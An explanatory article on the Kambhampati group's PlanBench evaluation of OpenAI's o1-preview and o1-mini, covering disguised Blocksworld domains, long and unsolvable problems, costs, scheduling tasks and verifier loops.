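# "Planning in Strawberry Fields": the Kambhampati group's evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

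## How PlanBench tests planning, and how language models did before o1

PlanBench is a collection of planning problems that test how well language models can work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University released it in 2022 and has since used it to test new models. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first in a series of models it had trained to spend more time on a problem before answering. The group tested both on PlanBench and wrote up the results within about a week.

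The write-up exists in three versions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a preliminary note by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, appeared in September 2024 and covers a toy world of stackable blocks and two disguised versions of it. "Planning in Strawberry Fields" (Strawberry was another name for o1) followed in October, with Atharva Gundawar as an additional author. It added harder planning domains, scheduling tasks and experiments in which a separate program checks the model's answers. The revised version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), was published in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research and also covers DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model of the same general kind. All the o1 results are for o1-preview and o1-mini, since the full o1 was not yet out when the group began. A notice on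 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) now lists both models as retired from the company's programming interface, so outsiders can no longer rerun the tests.

The September paper's title contains two abbreviations. LLM (large language model) here means a text model such as GPT-4o that was not specially trained to reason at length before answering. LRM (large reasoning model) is the authors' term for models such as o1-preview, which generate a long stretch of intermediate text first. OpenAI had made a similar distinction when it restarted its model numbering at 1.

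### What counts as a plan

The problems in PlanBench belong to classical planning, the simplest branch of the field, in which the solver knows every relevant fact and nothing happens by chance. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define such a problem by a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false (say, "block A is on the table") and the available actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which consist of facts it adds and facts it deletes. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, carrying out *a* produces the state

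*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is correct if each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Checking a plan against this definition takes no judgment, so a program can do it. Planning researchers write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for actions, starting states and goals. PlanBench generates problems in PDDL, turns them into English with sentence templates, and converts the model's answer back into PDDL. A plan validator then checks the actions one at a time. Because o1-preview did not always keep to the requested format, the group added a step for the o1 tests in which a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the answers as PDDL before the check.

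PlanBench marks each plan as simply right or wrong, and a plan doesn't have to be the shortest one to be right. In one example from the PlanBench paper, GPT-4 used six actions to solve a problem that needs four, moving a block it could have left alone, and the answer counted as correct. The benchmark also has seven other kinds of test, including finding an optimal plan, judging whether a given plan works, and repairing a plan after an unexpected change. GPT-4 did better on some of these than on generating plans. For example, it got 352 of 600 right when judging plans and 206 of 600 when generating them. When the group tests new models, though, it mostly uses plan generation in the blocks domain.

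### Blocksworld and its disguises

In Blocksworld, coloured blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and one hand moves them one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. There are four actions, and the right-hand column gives their names in Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version.

| Action | What must be true first | What changes | Mystery name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | It is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds it | Attack |
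| Put down a block | The hand holds it | It is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | Succumb |
| Unstack a block from another | It is on the other block and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds it; the other block is clear | Feast |
| Stack a block on another | The hand holds it; the other block is clear | It is on the other block and clear; the other is no longer clear; the hand is empty | Overcome |

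An example from the appendix to the September note has four blocks. The blue one sits on the orange one, while red and yellow stand alone on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue. The hand cannot pick up orange at the start, because blue is on top of it, so the plan has to begin by clearing it:

1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Put down blue.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. Without it the hand would still hold blue, and step 3 requires an empty hand.

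The same appendix restates this problem in Mystery wording. The blocks become objects *a* to *d*, with blue as *b* and orange as *c*. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", an empty hand becomes "harmony", holding a block becomes "pain", and one block on another becomes one object that "craves" another. At the start, object *b* craves object *c*, and the goal is for *c* to crave *b*. The solution is to feast *b* from *c*, succumb *b*, attack *c*, and overcome *c* from *b*. The prompt states all the rules, including that attack requires province, planet and harmony, so a solver needs no outside knowledge.

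Renaming does not affect a symbolic planner, a program that searches through states for a path to the goal. The planner uses names only to match an action's preconditions against the facts in the current state, so if every name changes consistently, the same actions are possible in the same states and lead to the same results. Fast Downward, the planner in the group's comparisons, solved all 600 test problems in each wording. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Drew McDermott brought disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the entrants' planners were not relying on knowledge of particular domains.

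The Mystery vocabulary has been public for some time, and a model's training text might include it. For the September note, the group therefore generated another obfuscated version, Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, which uses new random strings as names, such as "kip9uw781pv62umn" for "put down".

### Scores before o1

The fixed test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and each problem's shortest solution takes 2 to 16 actions. Any valid plan counts, so a solver can always move all the blocks onto the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With five blocks, this never takes more than 16 actions. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan.

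Early models fell far short of that. With one solved example in the prompt ("one-shot"), GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. By September 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues had results for ten LLMs, both one-shot and with no solved example ("zero-shot"). The figures are problems solved out of 600.

| Model | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
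|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | no data | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 |

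LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best result on plain Blocksworld, solving 376 problems, or 62.6%. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because a safety filter blocked all its answers as possibly dangerous content. Including a solved example in the prompt did not reliably help on the plain problems, and it lowered LLaMA 3 70B's score by well over half.

By September 2024, more than two years of larger and more expensive models had greatly raised scores on plain Blocksworld but left scores on Mystery Blocksworld close to zero. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) has since reported that Gemini-3-flash, a later Google model, averages 97% over four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

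The group tried to close the gap by giving the model the translation. In one prompt, they explained what each Mystery term meant for blocks and a hand, suggested that the model work with those meanings, and asked for the answer in the Mystery terms. LLMs are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the plain problems. If it could combine the two skills, its Mystery score should have risen most of the way to 35%, but it reached only 10%.

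The 2023 study also tried a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked GPT-4 to write out the state before and after each action and to justify the action. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved 54 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems (9%), so the 5% ceiling holds only for the ordinary prompts. Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider this a significant improvement, but it was about twice the one-shot score, which suggests that writing out the steps helped somewhat even in a model with no special training for it.

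### Approximate retrieval

The group had an explanation for the gap before o1-preview appeared. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) describes what LLMs do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, an LLM rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word from patterns in its training text. It can therefore produce combinations that nobody has written before, but it can also get wrong something that appeared in its training text many times. Kambhampati likens this to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, intuitive thought, whereas planning normally calls for the slow, deliberate thought of System 2.

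If that is right, a rising score on a familiar test is weak evidence of better planning, because a model trained on more text has more solved problems to draw on. Kambhampati compares this to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it but now mostly shows who has practised on lists of interview questions. Testers can get around this by renaming the actions and objects, which removes the words that would call up remembered text about stacking blocks but leaves the logic of the problem unchanged. A solver that works from the stated rules should score about the same on both versions, but GPT-4 solved 210 problems in the original version and 1 in the renamed version.

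Other results from the 2023 study support the same conclusion. When the group swapped the solved example in the prompt for a different one, an early version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions failed many of the problems it had been solving. After training on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, GPT-3 solved only 122 of 600. Most of GPT-4's failures were not near misses. The group re-marked its plans for plain Blocksworld under rules that allowed every action at any time and prevented anything an action achieved from being undone, and about 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal.

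GPT-4 did no better when the 2023 study used random strings instead of misleading words such as "attack" and "feast", solving 12 problems with an example in the prompt and none without. This is evidence against the objection that the words' meanings confused a model that could otherwise reason well. People may also find a puzzle harder once its words stop making sense, but the 50 participants saw only coloured blocks, so there is no human score to compare with the Mystery results. The gap between LLMs' scores on the coloured-block and Mystery problems is good evidence that they relied heavily on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence that they did no reasoning at all, which is closer to what Kambhampati concludes.

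*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), an essay from outside the group, says that in June 2024 its author considered the Blocksworld failures one of the three most compelling pieces of evidence against general reasoning in LLMs. GPT-4.1, a later LLM than those in the table, showed the same pattern on a different set of planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that it solved 20 tasks in their standard wording and none when they were disguised.

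OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, to train the o1 models to produce a long chain of intermediate text before answering, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes along the way. OpenAI found that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Based on OpenAI's description, Kambhampati's group called o1 an "approximate reasoner" in their September note, in contrast to the approximate retrievers before it, though they could only guess at how it worked.

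PlanBench could test that description, because better retrieval and reasoning should produce different results on it. A model that had only learned more block puzzles would do well on plain Blocksworld but fail when the names changed. With no example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 317 of the 600 Mystery problems, while the best LLM had solved five.

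## What o1-preview solved and where it failed

On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 problems with no example in the prompt, while the best LLM solved 376. The table compares o1-preview's results with those of o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Valmeekam and colleagues reported most of these figures in September 2024 and added o1-mini's score on the random-string version later.

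| Test set (600 problems, zero-shot) | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587 (97.8%) | 340 (56.6%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 317 (52.8%) | 115 (19.1%) |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 224 (37.3%) | 21 (3.5%) |

LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus solved more of the plain problems than o1-mini did. But o1-mini solved 115 of the Mystery problems, while LLaMA solved five and Claude none. Extra practice with block puzzles would have raised o1-mini's plain score first, so the o1 training seems to have helped with unfamiliar rules in particular.

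With a solved example in the prompt, o1-preview's score on the Mystery problems fell from 317 to 247. This fits OpenAI's guidance, which had advised users to keep prompts for the o1 models "simple and direct".

### What the random strings rule out

If the o1 models' training data included the Mystery vocabulary, it could have included solved problems, or just the information that "attack" means picking up a block. Knowing what the words stand for would be enough to turn a Mystery problem back into an ordinary one. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that scores on a fixed, public test set can only be an upper limit on a model's real ability.

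o1-preview solved 224 problems in the randomized version, and memory of the benchmark's vocabulary can't explain this because the random strings were new. The model may still have noticed that the four rules have the same structure as picking up and stacking blocks, and then used what it knew about Blocksworld. But it would have had to work that out from the rules themselves, and earlier LLMs could not make the connection even when the group gave them the translation.

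o1-preview solved 93 fewer problems with random strings than with the Mystery words. Some of that gap may be due to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the Mystery vocabulary before. Random strings are also awkward to copy. Each name is 16 characters long, and o1-preview had to reproduce it exactly, as did GPT-4o-mini when converting the answer for the validator. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A change of format is a less likely cause. The main text of the September note describes the random-string problems as written in PDDL, but the solvable example in its appendix uses the same kind of English as the Mystery problems.

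Renaming had a much larger effect between the plain problems and the Mystery ones, of which o1-preview solved 270 fewer. Its accuracy also fell in Logistics, a domain the group added in October, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. There, o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in their ordinary wording and 52% in disguise. So the model could work from unfamiliar rules about half the time, but it still depended heavily on familiar words. Newer models also lose accuracy when problems are disguised, according to *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025).

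### Longer problems

The 600 test problems are small, so the group also tested the models on 110 larger ones in plain Blocksworld, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them (23.6%), and most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. o1-mini solved 10%.

These problems are long, but moving every block to the table first still works. With *n* blocks, the whole plan takes at most 4(*n* − 1) actions, or 76 for 20 blocks. A solver that carried out this procedure without error would have solved all 110.

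One example in the September appendix shows how o1-preview slipped. Six blocks stand in a single tower, which from bottom to top runs *a*, *c*, *e*, *f*, *b*, *d*. The goal is a tower in the order *e*, *f*, *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. o1-preview's plan has 22 actions and begins like this:

1. Unstack *d* from *b*.
2. Put down *d*.
3. Unstack *b* from *f*.
4. Stack *b* on *c*.

Step 4 breaks the rules. Only *d* and *b* have left the tower at this point, so *e* is still on *c*, and the hand can stack a block only on one that is clear. This makes the whole plan invalid.

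Most of the remaining steps are sound. Steps 5 and 6 pick up *d* and stack it on *b*, but the actions from step 7 onwards work only if *b* and *d* are both on the table, separately. The plan takes apart the rest of the old tower, puts *f* on *e*, *a* on *f* and *c* on *a*, and finishes by picking up *b* and then *d* from the table. Putting *b* on the table at step 4 and deleting steps 5 and 6 would repair the plan and leave 20 actions, the fewest possible. Blocks *b*, *c*, *d* and *f* each have to move out of the way and back, *a* and *e* move once, and each of these ten moves takes two actions.

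In this case, o1-preview had a workable strategy but lost track of one fact about the blocks. We can't tell from one example how many of the other 83 failures were similar near misses.

o1-preview must have made more errors per action on the longer problems, because the greater number of actions does not by itself explain the fall from 97.8% to 23.6%. Suppose each action had the same probability *p* of being right, whatever the size of the problem. Every problem in the small set needs at least two actions, so a success rate of 97.8% implies that *p*² is at least 0.978. The chance of getting 40 actions right would then be *p*⁴⁰, or at least 0.64. Even if every long problem had needed the full 40 actions, o1-preview should have solved well over half of them, provided that its plans were not much longer than necessary.

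o1-preview may have done worse on the larger problems because they have more facts to keep track of. But the group also wrote the 600 small problems in English and the 110 larger ones in PDDL, and it had already found that earlier LLMs did better in English. The answers seem to differ in style too. In the appendix's English examples, o1-preview explained each step even though the prompt asked for only the actions. For a Mystery problem, it wrote out every action's preconditions and effects. Its answer to the six-block problem lists only the actions. The hidden reasoning may have included the same details, but outsiders couldn't check.

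Within the long set, where the format stayed the same, successes became rare beyond 28 actions, so larger problems were harder for o1-preview. But "Planning in Strawberry Fields" did not test the small problems in PDDL, so it is unclear how much of the 74-point fall was due to size and how much to the switch from English.

A limit on the model's reasoning may also have played a part. OpenAI's interface reported the length of the hidden reasoning behind each answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. On the Mystery problems, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens on average when the shortest plan was longer, but the number levelled off as problems grew harder. Token use also did not track the number of states that a search program would need to examine. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the reasoning in this early version and acknowledged that a cap could have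 lowered its maximum performance.

If they were right, some of the failures on long problems are specific to the preview. But the levelling-off does not prove there was a cap, because the model may have stopped early after being trained to answer after a certain amount of text. The six-block answer also does not suggest that the model ran out of room, since it contains a complete plan with an error near the beginning.

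Factors other than plan length also make problems difficult. In October the group tested o1-preview on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a warehouse onto marked squares, and the model solved 7 of 55 problems (12.7%). The player can't pull crates, so a crate pushed into a corner stays there and may make the goal unreachable. In Blocksworld and Logistics, a solver can always undo a bad move. Sokoban requires a solver to foresee the consequences of a move before making it, which probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

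### Problems with no solution

Some planning problems have no solution, and the right answer is to say so. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of network security, where an analyst may want to show that an attacker has no way into a system. LLMs had almost never recognised unsolvable problems, but when OpenAI launched the o1 models, its researcher Noam Brown said that o1 could.

To test the claim, the group took 100 problems from the small set and made each goal impossible by adding one condition. In one example, a goal that required block *d* to be on block *c* also required *c* to be on *d*. Four blocks can stand in only 73 arrangements, so a search program can quickly check them all and confirm that none meets the goal. The group changed the random-string version of the problems in the same way.

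| o1-preview's response | Blocksworld | Randomized Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem: stated that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problem: gave an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable problem: gave a full, false plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problem: wrongly called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

The bottom row affects how far a user could trust o1-preview when it called a problem impossible. On plain Blocksworld, it never said this of a solvable problem, so a user could have trusted the claim when the model made it. With random strings, it called about 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible and 11.5% of the solvable ones. With 100 problems in one group and 600 in the other, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the claim was almost no evidence that a problem was unsolvable.

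The disguise probably hurts here because it hides a physical constraint. Anyone who pictures real blocks can see that two of them can't each be on top of the other, but the rules never state this. A solver working with random strings has to derive it from the way each action adds and deletes facts.

When o1-preview gave a wrong answer, it sometimes added an odd justification. In one case it counted a goal condition as met because the condition had been true earlier in the plan, though not at the end. In another it treated *a* as on *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*. Valmeekam and colleagues joked that the model had gone from hallucinating to gaslighting. The second justification is less strange than they suggest, since in ordinary English a book on top of a pile is also on the table. They used PDDL for the unsolvable problems to rule out such readings, because in PDDL "on" has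 only the meaning that the actions give it.

The prompt may have lowered the 27% score. Its instructions were to find a plan and answer only with a sequence of actions, so a model that followed them exactly could not answer that there was no plan. Some of the empty plans may have been the closest it could get. The group marked them wrong, reasoning that an empty plan is correct only if the goal is already satisfied. Counting them all as correct would raise the Blocksworld score to 46%. The instruction to produce a plan may also have encouraged some of the false plans.

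A fairer test would have allowed "unsolvable" as an answer. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, that option on 50 tasks in five domains. Ten of the tasks were unsolvable, and the models recognised these in under 10% of attempts. They hardly ever called a solvable task impossible. Permission to answer "unsolvable" therefore does little by itself, though o1-preview might have made better use of it than ordinary LLMs such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its 27% is best read as a score under a prompt that did not offer that answer. The finding that it often produced confident plans for impossible goals holds up better, at least for users who ask for a plan without mentioning that there may not be one.

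### How much was chance

The o1 models ran at OpenAI's default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, so o1-preview could solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that this made the results harder to reproduce and that any particular answer might be due to chance.

Such flukes largely cancel out over hundreds of problems. If each problem counts as an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on 317 out of 600 is about four percentage points either way. For the long problems, 26 out of 110 fits a true success rate of roughly 17% to 32%. The differences between the plain, disguised and long problems are far larger than these margins. The Sokoban result is much less precise, because 7 out of 55 fits a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

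Randomness may also have systematically lowered the scores on long plans, since one badly chosen action can spoil a plan and long plans contain more actions.

### An independent test on other domains

Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin separately tested GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (September 2024), using six planning domains with about ten problems in each. They checked whether the plans worked and were as short as possible, and whether the models could cope with unfamiliar symbols.

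Wang and colleagues' results overlap most clearly with the PlanBench results in Tyreworld, a domain about changing flat tyres, in which the solver has to fetch the tools and do things like loosening the nuts and jacking up the car in the right order. o1-preview solved all ten problems in the ordinary wording, but only two of ten when Wang and colleagues replaced the names with random symbols. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, even in such a small sample. The effect of disguising names was therefore not limited to Blocksworld and Logistics or to the Arizona group's prompts.

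Overall, o1-preview was better than GPT-4 at obeying the rules of a domain and keeping track of what had changed. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model checking its own work, which is plausible, but they had to infer it from the finished answers because OpenAI hid the reasoning. They also found that working plans often contained unnecessary actions, which PlanBench's main test would not have detected.

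o1-preview had the most trouble with spatial reasoning. It adapted fairly well to new symbols in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, but did poorly in Termes, where robots build structures out of blocks and must climb on what they have built. It kept track of the situation less reliably as problems became more complex, especially when positions varied in more than one dimension. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model's memory and decision-making might be what limited it. They called their study a pilot and cautioned that the samples were small, so its success rates for individual domains are only rough estimates.

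## Cost, scheduling tasks and the effect of adding a verifier

PlanBench originally didn't record running time or price, because for an ordinary LLM neither depends on how hard a problem is. An LLM takes longer only if its answer is longer. The o1 models, however, generate more intermediate text for some problems than for others, so Valmeekam and colleagues began reporting costs and times alongside accuracy.

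### Paying for hidden reasoning

Companies that sell access to LLMs charge by the token, usually about five times as much for the answer as for the prompt. OpenAI billed o1-preview's hidden reasoning at the higher rate too, so users paid for text they couldn't read. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that users had no control over how much reasoning the model did, which made the price of an answer hard to predict. Within a week of the launch, they had spent $1,897.55 on the o1 experiments.

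| Model | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | $42.12 |
| o1-mini | $3.69 |
| GPT-4 | $1.80 |
| GPT-4o | $0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.02 |

o1-preview cost about 23 times as much as GPT-4 and 96 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If these averages hold for plain Blocksworld, a correct plan cost about 43 cents from o1-preview and less than one cent from Claude. But 45% of Claude's plans were wrong, so the low price is only useful to someone who can tell the good plans from the bad ones. On Mystery Blocksworld, where Claude solved nothing, the low price was no help at all.

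The group also compared running times with those of the planner Fast Downward.

| Average time per problem (seconds) | o1-preview | o1-mini | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40.4 | 10.8 | 0.265 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 83.4 | 35.5 | 0.265 |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 111.1 | no data | 0.265 |

Fast Downward was about 150 to 420 times faster than o1-preview, according to figures from Valmeekam and colleagues. That is between two and three orders of magnitude, though they describe the planner as "many orders of magnitude" faster. The comparison is a little unfair to o1-preview, which ran on OpenAI's servers and may have spent some of the time waiting, while the planner ran on a personal computer. Even so, o1-preview would take more than 18 hours to work through 600 random-string problems one after another, while Fast Downward would finish in under three minutes at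 almost no cost.

Renaming the actions and objects did not change Fast Downward's time, but o1-preview took almost three times as long with random strings as with coloured blocks, and it was also less accurate on the disguised problems.

Fast Downward only solves planning problems, and it needs them described in PDDL, whereas o1-preview can read them in English and do many other tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that one alternative for a buyer with a planning problem is to have a cheap LLM translate it into PDDL and let a planner solve it. The planner's answer is then correct for the translated problem, but the LLM may have mistranslated the original.

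### Scheduling tasks

"Planning in Strawberry Fields" added four scheduling tasks. In scheduling, the solver chooses times, places or resources for a set of things, such as meetings or hotel stays, so that the whole arrangement meets certain conditions. It does not have to keep track of a changing state, as it does in planning, where each action changes what the solver can do later.

- **Graph coloring:** The solver gives each point in a network one of a limited number of colours, and no two connected points may share a colour. Exam timetables have the same structure if the points are exams, the colours are time slots, and a line connects any two exams that have a student in common. o1-mini solved 96% of an older set of problems, and o1-preview solved 64% of a set with harder graphs.
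- **Calendar scheduling:** The solver finds a meeting time that suits everyone, given their existing appointments. o1-mini got 94% right.
- **Travel planning:** The solver puts together an itinerary, including transport, meals and accommodation, that stays within a budget and meets the traveller's other requirements. o1-preview managed this in 10% of cases.
- **Trip planning:** The solver chooses the order in which to visit several cities, with a set number of days in each and direct flights between them. o1-preview solved 4%.

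The wide range is probably due partly to the number of possibilities. A half-hour meeting in an eight-hour day has only 16 possible starting times if it begins on the hour or half-hour, so a solver can check them all. Ten cities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Travel planning is also demanding because a single broken condition makes the whole itinerary wrong. If an itinerary had ten conditions and a model met each one 80% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only about 11% of the time. A model that scores 10% could therefore be producing itineraries that are mostly right, although an itinerary that lacks a hotel for one night may still be of little use to a traveller.

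### How the loop works

It is much easier to check an itinerary than to find one, and the same is true of plans. Kambhampati's group had already built a method on this difference before the o1 models came out. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that LLMs can neither plan nor check their own plans reliably, but that they are good sources of approximate knowledge and so can suggest plans for other programs to check. They called this arrangement LLM-Modulo. With o1-preview or o1-mini in the LLM's place, the October paper calls it LRM-Modulo. It works as follows:

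1. A program sends the problem to the model.
2. The model proposes an answer.
3. The program converts the answer into a form that the verifier can read.
4. The verifier, which is ordinary software, checks the answer against every condition. If the answer is a plan, the verifier goes through the actions one at a time.
5. If the answer passes, the system outputs it and stops. If it fails, the program sends the verifier's criticism back to the model, which tries again.
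6. If no answer has passed after a set number of rounds, the system gives up.

o1-preview's failed plan for the six-block tower shows why this might help. A verifier would have stopped at the faulty fourth step and could have reported that *c* was not clear, which would have left the model with little to repair.

### What the verifier added

o1-preview's scores rose on all five of the tasks below.

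| Task | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Long Blocksworld problems | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Graph coloring, harder graphs | 64% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% |

The verifier doesn't generate plans, so these gains depended on o1-preview eventually proposing a correct one. It nearly always did on the long Blocksworld problems, but it still failed more than half the time in Sokoban, perhaps because feedback is less useful there. A verifier can report the move at which a plan fails, but the real mistake may have been pushing a crate into a corner many moves earlier.

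The smaller model, o1-mini, gained much less. It solved one of the 110 long Blocksworld problems (0.9%) on its own and 10% in the loop with the verifier. The leaderboard in *LLMs and Planning*, the page that accompanies the group's code, lists the 10% without mentioning the verifier, which makes o1-mini look better on long problems than it was on its own.

On the long Blocksworld problems, repeated attempts with a verifier raised the total cost but lowered the cost per solved problem. o1-preview alone cost $52.12 and solved 26 problems, or about $2.00 per solved problem. With the verifier, it cost $139.36 and solved 108, or about $1.29 each.

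These figures also give a clue about whether the criticism helped or whether o1-preview just had more chances to get lucky. If every retry had cost the same as a first attempt and had the same chance of success, the cost per solved problem would have stayed at about $2.00. Instead, the 82 additional problems cost $87.24, or about $1.06 each, even though o1-preview had failed them the first time. The later attempts must have succeeded more often or cost less than the first ones. Useful criticism would explain a higher success rate, but o1-preview may simply have used fewer reasoning tokens on its retries.

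In travel planning, repeated attempts alone could account for the whole gain. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one valid itinerary in 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is the score o1-preview reached with the verifier. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the verifier's criticism worked, though the criticism may still have helped, since real attempts at the same problem are not independent. In the group's earlier experiments with ordinary LLMs, more detailed feedback often made no difference, and most of the improvement remained when the group dropped the feedback and kept resending the original prompt until an answer passed.

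### What the verifier guarantees

If the verifier is sound (it never accepts a wrong answer), every answer the system outputs is correct, however unreliable the model is. A worse model only makes the system give up more often. o1-preview alone offered no such guarantee. Even on plain Blocksworld, where it got 13 of 600 problems wrong, a user could not tell from the answers which ones were wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this unacceptable where safety is at stake or a mistake cannot be undone.

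The guarantee covers only the conditions written into the verifier. A program can add up the cost of an itinerary and confirm that the flights exist, but it will accept a 5 a.m. departure for a traveller who hates early mornings unless someone has added a rule against early flights.

When the system gives up, there is no guarantee that the problem is impossible, because the model may just not have found the answer. A verifier would have helped by rejecting all the false plans that o1-preview produced for impossible goals. But it could not have confirmed the answers in which o1-preview correctly stated that no plan existed, because those answers contain no plan to check. So a security analyst can't use this kind of loop to prove that an attacker has no way into a network. A planner that searches every reachable state can prove this, as long as there are few enough states to search.

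### Why not just use a planner?

To check a plan, the verifier needs a description of the actions, including their preconditions and effects. Anyone who has that description in PDDL could give it to Fast Downward instead and pay almost nothing. This objection seems right for Blocksworld, where spending $139.36 to solve 108 of 110 problems makes sense as an experiment on o1-preview but not as a practical way to solve them.

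Valmeekam and colleagues instead recommend the loop for problems that have no simple PDDL description. In travel planning, for example, a programmer can write separate checks for the budget, the flights and the hotel nights without describing the whole task as a set of actions, and the model can supply general knowledge that nobody has written down. Kambhampati and colleagues had made a broader version of this argument in *Position*, where they objected to using LLMs merely as translators between people and planners.

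This is a reasonable answer, but it does not cover all the scheduling tasks. Graph colouring has its own specialised solvers, which need only the network and the number of colours. Trip planning has a few precise conditions, and a programmer who can write them as checks could probably also write them for a general constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The case for the loop is strongest when the conditions are easy to check one by one but hard to combine into a single formal description. Travel planning is the closest to this of the tasks here, and o1-preview still failed at it about a third of the time with the verifier's help.

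### Cheaper models with the same budget

If a verifier is available, the model paired with it does not have to be expensive. The group had already reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics by running an ordinary LLM in a loop with a verifier. Both scores are lower than o1-preview's without a verifier, but every plan the loop returned was correct.

In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini, which had solved only 53 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems, reached 97% with a verifier at a cost of $2.48. o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70. These differences are small enough to call a tie. More importantly, when GPT-4o-mini with the verifier failed, it would report that it had found no answer, while o1-mini would suggest a meeting time that someone could not make.

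In the 2025 journal version, Valmeekam and colleagues present a case study in which other ways of using extra computation at answer time do as well as the o1 models for the same money. This is plausible for some tasks, because for the price of one o1-preview answer, a user could buy about 23 answers from GPT-4 or 95 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and have a verifier pick out a correct one. This works only if the cheaper model is sometimes right. Claude solved none of the 600 Mystery problems, so even 95 attempts at each might not help much.

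For DeepSeek R1, the other reasoning model in the journal version, the leaderboard in *LLMs and Planning* gives scores next to o1-preview's.

| Test set | DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 43.3% | 52.8% |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 25.8% | 37.3% |
| Long Blocksworld problems | 53.6% | 23.6% |

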